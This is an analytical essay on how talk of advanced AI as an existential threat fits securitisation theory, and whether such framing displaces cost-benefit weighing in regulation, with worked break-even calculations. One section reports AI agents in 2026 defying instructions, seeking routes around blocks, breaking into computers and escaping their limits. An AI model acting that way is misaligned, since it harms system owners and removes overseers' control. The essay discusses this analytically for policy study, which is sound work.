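# Advanced AI as an existential threat: securitisation and the weighing of costs and benefits in regulation

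## What securitisation and cost-benefit scrutiny mean

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, and so accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Scholars of international relations in Copenhagen developed the idea in the late 1980s and the 1990s to explain how non-military issues, such as migration or pollution, became security issues. Others have since applied it to cyberattacks, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI).

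AI is an obvious candidate for securitisation, because a number of researchers and company heads describe the most advanced systems as a danger to humanity's existence while governments are still working out how far to regulate them. Governments commonly assess a proposed regulation with a cost-benefit analysis, in which officials estimate what it would gain and lose, usually in money, and compare the two. This practice is hard to reconcile with talk of survival, since someone who believes survival is at stake has little reason to ask what protecting it would cost. Evidence is needed to establish whether such talk has displaced the weighing of costs and benefits for advanced AI, and that evidence is hard to interpret without precise definitions of securitisation and cost-benefit scrutiny.

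### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

The standard statement of securitisation theory is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the book, they kept the traditional link between security and survival but moved attention from the threats themselves to how people construct them. They studied how this happens in five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

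Suppose a president tells parliament that foreign investors are about to buy the country's power grid, that the purchase would end the country's independence, and that the government needs the right to seize their shares without a court order. The president is the securitising actor, the person who presents the issue as a threat to survival. The purchase is the threat, and the country's independence is the referent object, the thing to be protected. Parliament is the audience that must accept the claim, and seizure without a court order is the exceptional measure. If parliament rejects the claim, the president has made a securitising move, but securitisation has not occurred.

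Politicians call problems grave every day, usually without securitising them. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how US texts describe AI, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) write that securitisation requires a perceived threat to existence, a sense of urgency, and a readiness to bypass established political or social norms. Gad and Petersen (2012) quote the 1998 book's phrase for that readiness, "justifying actions outside the normal bounds of political procedures".

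The theory borrows the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language. A speech act is an utterance that does something as well as describing something, such as a promise or a bet. Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* treated the word "security", when spoken by a state's representative, as an act that claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. He drew on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that a sovereign with the duty to keep the peace also has the right to judge what that requires. Wæver saw a danger that those in power could label an issue a security problem to gain control over it, and he thought this was hard to prevent. He even wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". The 1998 framework is less one-sided because the audience can reject the claim. E-International Relations'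 *Securitisation Theory*, written for students new to the subject, reduces the analysis to asking whose security is at issue, from what, and by whom.

None of this settles whether the danger is real. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress, to securitise an issue successfully is to persuade people that it threatens survival, which an issue may or may not do. People can accept an imaginary threat, and a real one can fail to find an audience. So to say that someone has securitised AI is no refutation of that person's warnings, although critics sometimes use the word as if it were. What the theory does lead one to expect is that attention will follow acceptance more closely than it follows harm. Andrej Zwitter and de Wilde once set two figures side by side: traffic accidents killed about 150,000 people a year in 56 states, while terrorist attacks killed an average of 5,312 a year worldwide between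 1994 and 2004. Terrorism nonetheless had top priority in security debates. (The comparison is less damning than it looks. Past averages are a poor guide to the worst attack that terrorists might carry out, and for some dangers the worst case is the whole worry.)

The scale of the referent object, the thing to be protected, matters for AI. In 1995 Wæver insisted that security refers to the state, and that talk of the security of individuals or of the world derived its meaning from this. By 2009 he and Buzan had broadened this view to include macrosecuritisation, which operates on a scale above the state and brings many smaller securitisations together under one overarching threat. When speakers present AI as a danger to the whole species, the referent object is humanity. In national securitisation it is the state, usually threatened by a rival. Buzan and Wæver suspected that states work better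 than humanity as referent objects, because a state has a clearly defined other to set itself against.

The two scales can also support each other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons and requires its own developers to install safeguards. The state acts for its own security, but the safeguards also make other countries safer.

The word "existential" has two senses that are easily confused. In securitisation theory, any referent object, such as a state, a language or a currency, can face an existential threat. The literature on AI usually uses the narrower sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, when he defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. Existential framing, the description of advanced AI as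 something that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, uses Bostrom's sense. A defence official who says that losing the AI race to China would be existential is using the older sense, and may want the opposite policy from someone who uses Bostrom's.

Later scholars, many of them from the Paris School, thought the Copenhagen account put too much weight on dramatic declarations. They argued that security also works through routine administration, such as watch lists, surveillance systems and the daily practice of officials. A clerk who adds a question about travel history to a visa form declares no emergency, but over some years such forms can change how a state treats foreigners more than any address to parliament. Elected politicians also fuse security with "normal" politics, as Andrew Neal shows in a case study of the UK Parliament described in PRIO's *Book review* of his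 *Security as Politics*. Anyone studying the securitisation of AI therefore has to examine licence forms and reporting duties as well as speeches.

### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

If security can be routine, a contrast between emergency and normality is too coarse. Other writers had worried that talk of risk makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to merely hypothetical dangers. In his 2012 article on climate change, *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry responded by separating the language of risk from that of threat. He used "riskification" to mean describing an issue in terms of risks so as to justify precaution and safety margins. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, then looked for threat-oriented and risk-oriented securitisation in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas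 Graells adapted the resulting scheme to AI, and the table gives it in slightly simpler words.

| | Threat-based security | Risk-based security | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the issue | Direct harm that endangers the existence of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can measure, adjust and govern |
| What the plan aims at | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The greatest benefit, through trade-offs with other goods |
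| What the description justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution, including safety margins | Giving up some of one good to get more of another |

These are ideal types, and real policy lies between them. In *Variations of riskification*, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) describe a scale with ordinary policymaking, such as education, at one end, classical securitisation at the other and degrees of riskification in the middle. They studied local documents and interviewed officials and experts in four cities exposed to flooding: Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen. In all four, they found that risk was managed technically and with little urgency. This fell short of a state of emergency, but they still saw harm in it, because experts handled the subject largely out of public view and wider social questions were neglected. They warn that,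 in principle, an image of dangers everywhere may even support broader exceptional measures than a single dramatic threat would.

A government's language can also differ from its procedures. In their national study, Rhinard and colleagues found risk-oriented securitisation that governments presented as business as usual. The wording of a government's documents is therefore an unreliable guide to how it weighs a danger. Barquet and colleagues examine what people say, which actors take charge and which tools they use. An impact assessment is one such tool, and a government can keep or drop it regardless of what its ministers say.

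### Why a threat should get less weighing

In the table, trade-offs belong to ordinary politics, for a reason Wæver set out in 1995. He defined a security problem as one that can undercut a state's political order and thereby "alter the premises for all other questions". A state that has lost its sovereignty no longer decides about schools or pensions. A threatened state must therefore deal with the threat first, since otherwise "all other questions will become irrelevant", and must put as much effort into it as it can. His model was war as the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz described it. Going to war is a political decision, but a state already at war has to follow war's own rules, under which each side must use everything it has.

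Let B be the benefit of a protective measure and C its cost. In ordinary politics, a government adopts the measure if B is greater than C, so a large enough cost can rule out any measure. A government that thinks in terms of risk adds a safety margin, m, and adopts the measure if B + m is greater than C. Cost still counts, but for less. If survival ranks strictly ahead of all other goods, the government compares measures by their effect on survival and considers C only when two protect equally well. Philosophers call this ranking lexical because a dictionary sorts words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

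Under a lexical ranking, a careful estimate of C rarely changes the decision, so officials have little reason to produce one. The prediction to test is therefore that the more a government or firm treats an issue as a threat, the less it weighs the costs and benefits of acting on it.

The claim that a threat must come first rules out comparing costs and benefits, whatever the size of the danger. A disaster that might kill a million people makes B enormous, but an analyst can still weigh B against a cost, as economists have done even with human extinction.

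The claim to absolute priority is hard to sustain. Almost every danger is a matter of probability, and a government that gave absolute priority to reducing the chance of ruin would spend its whole budget on ever smaller reductions. Threats can also conflict. Limits on AI development might protect humanity, but a defence ministry might think they give a hostile state the advantage. When survival is at stake either way, somebody still has to weigh the options. Exceptional measures can also promote AI development rather than restrict it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to speed up work on artificial general intelligence. If the prediction is right, a measure of that kind should escape scrutiny of its costs as easily as a ban.

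Some scholars doubt the prediction. An article on climate change at E-International Relations quotes de Wilde, one of the three founders, writing in 2008 that securitisation sets off two debates, one about the risk assessment behind the claim and one about the strategy for meeting it. An alarming claim may therefore draw more scrutiny than a dull one, at least for a while. *Transformative securitization* is an article on how Denmark and Norway responded to COVID-19, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and climate change. It reports that some responses strengthened the executive and narrowed deliberation, while others, above all on climate, came from citizens and opened up debate. These findings are evidence against the idea that securitisation always silences people. They are weaker evidence about whether costs and benefits get weighed, because citizens can debate a measure at length without anyone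 estimating what it costs.

Whether a threat claim succeeds may also depend on the policy field it enters. Barquet and colleagues name three features of a field that can deflect or block securitisation: authority split between departments or levels of government, a settled culture of tolerating some risk, and established industries with their own interests, of which AI has many.

### How governments weigh a rule

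A cost-benefit analysis in the full sense covers all the gains and losses from a measure, whoever they affect. An impact assessment is the official document in which a government sets out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule; in the United States it is usually called a regulatory impact analysis. Most of the arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to compare the deaths a safety rule prevents with sums of money, because the analyst needs to put a monetary value on preventing a death.

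Cost-benefit analyses usually convert lives saved into money using the value per statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation adopted this figure for 2024. It is not the price of a particular person's life, or the amount someone would accept in return for certain death.

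Suppose a transport department proposes that every new lorry carry side guards to keep cyclists from falling under the wheels. The guards would cost hauliers $300 million a year, and engineers expect them to prevent 30 deaths. At $13.7 million per death prevented, the benefit is $411 million. That exceeds the cost by $111 million, so the department has a case for the rule.

Now suppose the engineers can estimate only that the guards would prevent between 15 and 40 deaths. The benefit then ranges from about $206 million, which is less than the $300 million cost, to $548 million, which is well above it. The department can use break-even analysis to find how many deaths the guards would have to prevent for benefits to equal costs. Dividing $300 million by the $13.7 million value of each death prevented gives just under 22. The department then has to judge whether preventing at least 22 deaths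 is plausible, which is often easier than estimating how many the guards will prevent.

The method is especially useful for rare disasters. If a dam burst and killed all 2,000 people in the town below, the loss of life would come to $27.4 billion at the official value. If strengthening the dam costs $50 million a year, the work pays for itself once it lowers the yearly chance of a collapse by about 0.18 percentage points, or one in 550. Engineers know enough about dams to judge whether that is plausible. For a danger without a track record, where experts' estimates differ by factors of a thousand, the break-even figure is just as easy to calculate but much less useful, because nobody can say whether the measure would reach it.

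The same dam shows how describing a danger differently can change the way a government handles it. While the concern is ageing concrete, the ministry publishes its cost-benefit calculations and perhaps adds a margin for safety. Then the intelligence service reports that a hostile state plans to blow up the dam. The government posts soldiers, closes the valley road and classifies the file. There are still 2,000 people below the dam, and the yearly chance of a collapse may be no higher than before, but it would now seem odd to ask in public whether the benefit of posting soldiers justifies the cost.

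### What would show a difference

If existential framing changes how governments and firms weigh AI, the change should be visible in practice, and there are three outcomes to check.

Whether the rules require a cost-benefit analysis is a separate question from whether anyone does one. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, told US agencies to assess the costs and benefits of significant rules, but it exempted rules concerning a military or foreign affairs function. An official who moves an issue into that category removes the duty without having to argue against it. A company with no legal duty to do an analysis may still do one for its own purposes.

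Even where an analysis exists, its result depends heavily on which costs and benefits it counts. The lorry calculation would change if it included cyclists who survive with injuries, or the extra fuel that heavier lorries burn. With a new technology, the largest costs and benefits are often the hardest to identify. An impact assessment can run to hundreds of pages and still omit both the benefits people lose when a rule delays the technology and the small chance of catastrophe that the rule might reduce. The first omission understates the rule's costs, and the second understates its benefits.

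Regulation also depends on who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas for most household goods the regulator must show harm before imposing a ban. Under the precautionary principle, lack of proof of harm is not a sufficient reason to delay protection against serious damage, which favours an approach closer to the drug model. For advanced AI, the choice is between requiring developers to demonstrate safety and requiring governments to demonstrate danger.

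Shifting the burden of proof doesn't by itself show that regulators have stopped weighing costs and benefits. Sellers of medicines bear the burden of proof, yet regulators still weigh the benefits and harms of medicines carefully. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a related point about the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, which required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on training and test results. They argue that such duties are standard in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries and fit comfortably within normal politics.

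Showing that frightening language caused a government to relax its scrutiny is harder than showing that scrutiny was relaxed. A government that skips its impact assessment in a crisis may have run out of time, and a serious danger will tend to produce both frightening language and hurried rules, even if the language didn't cause the hurry. The most useful comparisons are therefore between dangers of similar size that people describe differently, or between the treatment of one danger before and after its description changed.

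## How a technology differs from a state or a population as a threat

Securitisation theorists built their model on threats made up of people. Wæver took it from national security, where the threat is a rival state. The standard case outside the military field is migration, where politicians present a population as the danger. Advanced AI fits neither pattern well. This matters for weighing costs and benefits because the kind of threat affects who is there to object when nobody counts the costs of protection.

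The table compares the three in their typical form. Exceptions are easy to find in every row.

| | Rival state | Population, such as migrants | Technology, such as advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | A government means harm, or could choose to do it | People move to work, join family or escape danger; any harm is a side effect | None in the usual sense, though people can misuse it and some systems pursue goals |
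| Boundaries | Territory, a government, armed forces | A legal category that the receiving state draws | Software that people can copy, with no fixed line between dangerous and ordinary systems |
| Who raises the alarm | Ministers, generals, intelligence services | Politicians, police, border officials | Technical experts, including the makers |
| Benefits from the same object | Trade | Labour, taxes, family ties | Large promised gains from the capabilities that people fear |
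| Who bears the measures | The rival, and soldiers, taxpayers and exporters at home | Mainly migrants, who usually cannot vote | Developers, investors, users, and people waiting for a benefit |
| How the emergency could end | Treaty, defeat or a change of government | Arrivals fall, or politicians drop the subject | Convincing evidence of safety, lasting controls, or habit |

### Threats with and without an enemy

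The security scholar Rita Floyd asks when securitisation is morally justified, and part of her answer depends on where a threat comes from. Her chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* (2024) calls a threat agent-intended if somebody deliberately directs it at somebody else, as in a cyber-attack. An agent-caused threat is an unintended result of what people do, such as climate change, and Floyd also includes illegal immigration in this category. She separates agent-caused threats that come from obliviousness, where people don't realise that their actions endanger others, from those that come from harmful neglect, where people fail to guard against harm they could have foreseen. An agent-lacking threat, such as an insect-borne disease, does not originate with human agents.

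Migrants therefore lack hostile intent on this scheme, even when politicians describe migration as an invasion. AI is harder to classify. A group that uses a model to design a pathogen poses an intended threat. A company that releases a system whose dangers it should have noticed is guilty of harmful neglect. A system that escaped human control would be more like a disease, except that people built it. Even familiar dangers can be hard to classify. In a talk, Floyd (2021) counted COVID-19 as agent-caused, while the criminologist Ian Loader, in the journal symposium that opens with Floyd's *Symposium introduction*, gives pandemics as an example of a threat that lacks an agent.

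An emergency can arise without an enemy. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd points out that governments' responses to COVID-19 went well beyond rhetoric, even though nobody had intended the threat.

A state has borders and a government that can negotiate. With a suspect population, the officials who fear it help decide who belongs to it, and they can make mistakes. Floyd recalls in *The Morality of Security* (2019) that London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, in 2005 after wrongly suspecting him of terrorism. A regulator who wants to cover only dangerous AI systems has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power used in training, and technical progress can make that threshold obsolete within a few years.

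The row on who bears the measures may matter most for cost-benefit scrutiny. Migrants who wait years in detention have few ways to make a finance ministry count that cost, whereas AI developers have lawyers, lobbyists and millions of customers. The costs of restricting AI are therefore likely to get more attention than the costs of restricting migration, even if people talk about survival just as much in both debates. This applies mainly to costs that fall on developers, because a patient whose treatment arrives five years late because of an AI rule will probably never know about the delay.

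Emergencies over a technology also end differently, because nobody can surrender on its behalf. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, starts from David Collingridge's dilemma: early on, people know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and by the time they know enough, control has become slow and expensive. Rabitz adds an international version, in which uncertainty and the unequal capacities of states hinder strong common rules while a technology is new. Later, agreement gets easier, but by then industries and institutions have grown up around the technology, and states mostly harden the weak rules they already have. He illustrates this with nuclear power and synthetic biology, but these examples do not test it. If he is right, a rule that governments improvise during an AI scare could outlast the scare by decades.

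### Corry on risk as a separate kind of security

Corry's theory of riskification explains how a danger without an enemy can still produce security politics. He distinguishes a threat, which directly causes harm, from a risk, which is a condition that makes harm possible, and therefore calls the politics of risk "second-order". A government can shoot down a missile, but it can only manage a condition, usually for a long time, so risk politics leads to precaution and has no obvious end. Giving risk a separate logic also allowed Corry to keep the Copenhagen concept of securitisation precise instead of stretching it to cover every safety margin.

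The two logics can support the same act. Paul Roe, replying to Floyd in the symposium, gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One argument for the war was that Saddam Hussein's future weapons threatened his neighbours, and that removing his regime would remove the threat. Another was that such weapons might spread to terrorist groups that nobody could yet name. Roe classes this second argument as risk management, even though it was used to support a war, so describing a threat as a risk does not guarantee mild measures.

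A speaker who uses threat language about AI says that a particular system, or a rival's system, will harm us, while one who uses risk language says that poor testing, weak security at laboratories and commercial haste make a disaster more likely. Only risk language leaves an obvious place to ask how large a safety margin is worth its cost.

Climate policy offers some evidence of what follows when a threat is described in extreme language. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) examined international debates about cutting emissions, adapting to warming and climate as a security problem. It found that speakers often used apocalyptic images, but that exceptional measures rarely followed. Instead, the images helped to legitimise routine risk management. By analogy, talk of extinction from AI could lead to audits and reporting duties, with cost scrutiny largely intact. But climate damage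 mostly builds up over decades, while many people who fear advanced AI fear a sudden loss of control, which would leave less time for routine risk management.

### The authority of technical experts

Cyber security is a closer precedent in this respect. In 1998 the Copenhagen School (Buzan, Wæver and their colleagues) ruled it out as a distinct field of security, on the grounds that hacking had no cascading effects on other security issues. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) argued that later events had made this judgement out of date, and described three forms of securitisation that were especially prominent in the field.

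In research on cyber security, "hypersecuritisation" refers to scenarios in which a damaged network rapidly brings down finance, society and the armed forces. No such cascade has ever happened. Cold War strategists could point to Hiroshima, while people who warned of cyber disaster had to borrow analogies such as an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Without a precedent, critics can call the scenario exaggerated but can't show that it is impossible, and its scale makes ignoring it look reckless. Warnings of human extinction from AI have almost exactly the same structure.

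"Everyday security practices" link the large-scale scenario to ordinary experiences, such as card fraud, and involve the public in the defence. Users become both partners and potential dangers. FBI officials, for example, suggested driving licences for computer owners.

In "technification", speakers present an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve and assume that the technology serves a politically neutral purpose. This gives experts the authority to speak about the unknown. In 1991 a US board of computer scientists warned that terrorists might soon do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". Outsiders could hardly check such claims because they lacked the knowledge, and military and business secrecy hid much of the evidence. Hansen and Nissenbaum think combining technification with securitisation is particularly effective at shutting down political argument, because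 the danger seems too grave for amateurs and the remedy too technical. They consider environmental debates more open because participants repeatedly dispute the evidence openly and expect the public to know more.

Their main case is Estonia. In April and May 2007, after the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of the president, parliament, news media and two largest banks with traffic. Estonian officials spoke of terrorism and national security, and newspapers wrote of the first war in cyberspace. NATO declined to treat it as a military attack, partly because nobody could prove that the Russian state was behind it. The alliance did adopt a cyber defence policy and back a new centre in Tallinn. Statements by computer experts filled the coverage, and the grievances of Estonia's ethnic Russians dropped out of it. The two scholars acknowledge that this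 is one case and that most of their other material is American.

US governments treated the private sector as jointly responsible for cyber security because it owned much of the network and knew most about it. AI concentrates these roles further. The leading AI companies own the systems, know most about them, warn of the danger and would have to apply many of the safeguards. No rival state is in this position, building the threat while helping its target understand and defend against it.

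When a company calls its own product dangerous, the warning can be more believable because it goes against the company's commercial interest. The company may also be advertising how powerful the product is and inviting rules that only large companies can afford. The makers are the best source on what a safety rule would cost, but they have an incentive to quote high figures for rules that hurt them and low ones for rules that hurt their competitors.

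Technification does not necessarily bring cost-benefit analysis, even though both are work for experts. A committee of safety engineers might carefully estimate how often a model fails without estimating what a hospital would lose from a year's delay. Hansen and Nissenbaum also warn against confusing a handover to technicians with a return to ordinary politics. The alarm may die down without anyone debating the trade-off.

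### Whether disobedient agents have intentions

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, for instance by running programs and using websites. Agents that act against their instructions, as several did in 2026, make it harder to say that a technology has no intentions.

An AI agent that finds one route blocked and looks for another is behaving purposefully, unlike a flood. Purposeful behaviour need not be hostile. An agent may break into a computer because doing so helps it finish a task, without any ill will towards the owner. Purpose also does not make an agent answerable in the way a government is, which can receive a threat or an offer and keep or break a promise. A treaty with a model would probably be worth little if its developer could retrain it the following week. Disobedience is therefore good evidence that an AI has a purpose but poor evidence that it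 is hostile or answerable, and AI still looks rather unlike a rival state.

Purpose alone may nevertheless be enough for threat-based politics. An agent that breaks into a network is a direct cause of harm in Corry's sense, and a speaker can present it as an adversary. Someone who thinks in terms of risk would instead ask which training methods and lapses of supervision made the break-in possible. As in Estonia, it may also be unclear who was responsible, since the agent might have followed orders from its owner or a hijacker, or done something that nobody chose.

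Floyd counts harm as foreseeable if a reasonable person could have foreseen it. Before the first known case of an agent breaking out of its limits, a developer might have claimed not to know that this could happen. After several public cases, that claim is no longer plausible, and further harm of the same kind looks like neglect. The more often agents disobey, the stronger the case for holding their developers responsible, though one might expect the opposite from talk of machines with a will of their own.

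### Whether the benefits stay in view

Rabitz assumes that states jointly regulate technologies both to obtain their benefits and to limit their risks. There are reasons to expect the same of AI, even when people describe it as a danger to survival. Anyone who explains why an AI system could be dangerous has to say what it is capable of, and the same capability, such as designing molecules, is the reason people want it. By contrast, a politician who warns about migrants can leave out the taxes they pay. AI developers who issue warnings also have to explain why they keep building, and they usually point to the benefits.

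Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts from US government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and counted how often themes occurred together. "Benefit" occurred with "risk" 40 times, with "threat" 6 times and never with "adversary". Part of the difference between "risk" and "threat" arises because "risk" was about three times as common, but "benefit" still occurred with about 3.5 of every hundred mentions of "risk", compared with 1.6 of every hundred mentions of "threat". This fits the idea that benefits get less attention when something is presented as an enemy, although the sample is small and hand-picked, and a text can mention a benefit next to a risk without comparing them.

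In the opposite case, benefits stay in the speech but serve a different function. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) contrasts commercial AI, which companies build to sell, with AI that states treat as a strategic asset, a means of "survival and dominance". The contrast is useful, although the paper is a taxonomy and offers little evidence of how governments behave. As long as economic growth is just a reason to want AI, a finance ministry can ask how much growth to expect and how much of it is worth giving up for safety. Once growth matters because it keeps the country ahead of a rival, the lead itself becomes the referent object. Slower growth is then treated as a second danger to survival instead of being weighed against safety, and the argument is about which danger is nearer.

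The size of the promises can have a similar effect. Hansen and Nissenbaum noticed that the US cyber strategy of 2003 paired its disaster scenarios with a future in which computers would be as dependable as electric light. Arguments about AI pair human extinction with the end of disease. The cost of compliance or a slightly faster diagnosis looks trivial beside either prospect, yet an impact assessment can measure effects of that size.

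A ministry is weighing AI's benefits, rather than only citing them, if a change in their size would change its decision. For example, it might keep a testing rule that delayed useful products by two months but relax the rule if the delay were two years. A ministry that would fund a national AI programme however small the expected gain, because it considers falling behind unthinkable, is only citing the benefits. Because AI is both a possible threat and a source of benefits, its benefits are harder to ignore than those of migration. But they are probably easiest to ignore when speakers name a rival.

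### Floyd's conditions for a just emergency

Floyd's work shows that a security claim need not end the weighing. Floyd models her theory on the just war tradition, which for centuries has tried to limit when and how states fight. She notes that exceptional measures can cost people their civil liberties, increase police powers, alienate suspect groups and weaken democracy, and that they often affect the wider population as well as their targets. Floyd allows an actor to begin securitisation only under five conditions:

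1. There is an objective existential threat, meaning a danger that is sufficiently likely to destroy something or to change its essential character.
2. The thing in danger deserves protection. Human beings always do; a state does only if it meets basic human needs and respects those of outsiders.
3. The actor sincerely intends to protect what it says it is protecting.
4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm, and only the good named in the just cause counts.
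5. Securitisation has a reasonable chance of success, and a better one than less harmful alternatives.

Floyd uses "objective" to mean that the available evidence supports the belief, since nobody has hindsight when deciding. This makes the first condition the most disputed one for AI, because experts disagree about what the evidence supports.

The fourth condition is stricter than a cost-benefit analysis. A cost-benefit analysis approves a measure if its expected protection and other gains together outweigh its harm, while Floyd requires the expected protection alone to outweigh the harm. For example, a government might use emergency powers to run a crash programme to secure a national lead in AI. If officials value the protection at 40 units, the commercial gains at 100 and the harm at 60, the programme passes a cost-benefit analysis by 140 to 60 but fails Floyd's test by 40 to 60. The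 government could still pursue the commercial gains by ordinary means, but it could not use them to justify using emergency powers.

Whether an emergency halt to AI development is justified can depend on whether delayed benefits count as harm. Suppose a halt provides 50 units of protection, infringes rights worth 30 and delays medicines worth 35. If the delay is a harm, the total harm is 65, which outweighs the protection, and the halt fails. If the delay is only a postponed benefit, the harm is 30 and the halt passes. Floyd's wording does not settle this. An economist would count the delay, and it seems hard to deny that a patient who dies waiting has lost something.

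When the stated aim is to protect humanity's survival, even a small reduction in risk has a huge expected value, and almost any harm becomes proportionate. The limits on securitisation then have to come mostly from the conditions on likelihood and success. Floyd's criteria are deliberately strict, and in a passage that Loader quotes, she allows that no real securitisation may ever have met them.

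Even when exceptional measures are permissible, they are not necessarily obligatory. *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* argues that they become obligatory only after less harmful measures have been tried at least once and failed. Floyd makes an exception where the evidence is already clear, as when ballistic missiles are on their way. These conditions are hard to apply to extinction from AI, because nobody could learn from the failure of an ordinary measure if it killed everyone, yet the danger is far less certain than an approaching missile. Smaller failures might provide the evidence, for instance if a model passed the required tests and then did serious but limited damage.

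Roe objects that Floyd looks for the exception in harmful measures, whereas the Copenhagen School was concerned with process, the "silence and speed" with which a government acts. A legislature can deliberate at length and still pass a brutal law. Roe's emphasis is more useful for cost-benefit scrutiny, because the severity of an AI law doesn't show whether it was fully assessed. Loader adds that officials often deny they are securitising anything, so the people who ought to apply Floyd's conditions may say the conditions don't apply.

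### Who speaks for humanity

Floyd accepts humans in general as worth protecting, but it is a separate question whether anyone should run a security policy in the name of humanity. The political scientist Nathan Sears took up that question in a 2020 essay, "Existential Security", and Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, set out his case before answering it. Sears found that neither national security, which protects states, nor the rival approach of human security, which protects individuals, was adequate to dangers that could end civilisation. He argued that people can now cause destruction on a planetary scale, while the means of protection remain national. He therefore proposed to make humanity the referent object and to use the political force of the word "security" to give such dangers the urgency they lacked. He thought the logic of protecting something from threats to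 its survival would stay the same whatever was being protected.

Hobson and Corry doubt this. The language of security developed alongside sovereign states, the Cold War and the division between us and them, and they fear that applying it to the planet will bring in national security practices. They also ask who defines humanity. Colonial powers classed some peoples as part of nature rather than as human, and speaking of a single "humanity" obscures how unequally people cause and suffer from extreme risks. Whoever decides what threatens the species, and what may be done about it, gains something close to sovereign power. In the worst case, they write, a "global security elite" would pursue its own interests in humanity's name.

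Their other concern follows from Corry's distinction. A threat is specific and therefore limited, but conditions that might one day lead to harm are everywhere. If existential risks replace threats and are still used to justify exceptional measures, security politics could spread without natural limit. Their example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to global surveillance to stop anyone from misusing a future technology.

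The objection concerns power and leaves open whether the danger is real. Sears could reply that national security also serves the powerful, and that refusing to speak for humanity would not remove a shared danger. Hobson and Corry credit him with forcing the question of what security should mean when hazards cross every border. Their warning applies directly to AI, where a handful of companies and two or three states lead the field. If they agreed, for humanity's sake, that nobody else may train the most capable systems, they would keep most of the benefits, and countries without such systems would bear much of the burden. An assessment that added up gains and losses for the world as a whole could favour this arrangement without showing which countries lost by it.

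## What cost-benefit calculations show when extinction is possible

The arithmetic used for the dam also applies to human extinction, with larger numbers, so a cost-benefit analysis is still possible when AI is claimed to threaten human survival. It is less certain that the analysis gives an answer a finance ministry could use.

### A break-even calculation for an AI rule

Suppose the United States is considering a rule that makes developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, test each model thoroughly before release. Compliance would cost $50 billion a year. For simplicity, assume the only benefit is a lower chance that AI kills everyone in the country. Valuing the lives of about 340 million Americans at $13 million each, slightly below the official value per statistical life, puts the loss at about $4.4 quadrillion. The rule would break even if it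 cut the yearly chance of extinction by roughly 1 in 88,000, which is $50 billion divided by $4.4 quadrillion.

A loss of $4.4 quadrillion is more than a hundred times what the country produces in a year, but the calculation can still use it because the value per statistical life applies to small reductions in risk, and the rule offers a small reduction. The rule costs each American about $147 a year. Judging by what people pay to avoid other small risks, they would pay that much to lower their own yearly chance of dying by 1 in 88,000.

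If testing also slows the spread of useful AI and costs the economy $150 billion a year in lost output, the total is $200 billion and the break-even figure rises to about 1 in 22,000. (Analysts have put counter-terrorism spending through the same kind of sum.)

Both figures are tiny, but whether a rule would pass still depends on how large the danger is to begin with. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran a tournament on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that have worked well in geopolitics. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report the estimates in the first column of the table. The other columns spread each estimate evenly over 78 years and show the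 share of the danger that the rule would have to remove.

| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Yearly chance | Share to remove if the rule costs $50 billion a year | Share to remove if it costs $200 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, upper quartile: 12% | 1 in 650 | 0.7% | 3% |
| AI experts, median: 3% | 1 in 2,600 | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, upper quartile: 1% | 1 in 7,800 | 9% | 35% |
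| Superforecasters, median: 0.38% | 1 in 20,500 | 23% | 93% |
| AI experts, lower quartile: 0.25% | 1 in 31,200 | 35% | More than all of it |

If the median expert's estimate of the risk is right, a $200 billion rule has to remove about an eighth of the danger to justify its cost. That sounds achievable, but if the median superforecaster is right, the rule has to remove nearly all of the danger, which seems out of reach. No experiment can settle which estimate is correct, and the share of the danger that testing would remove is also a guess.

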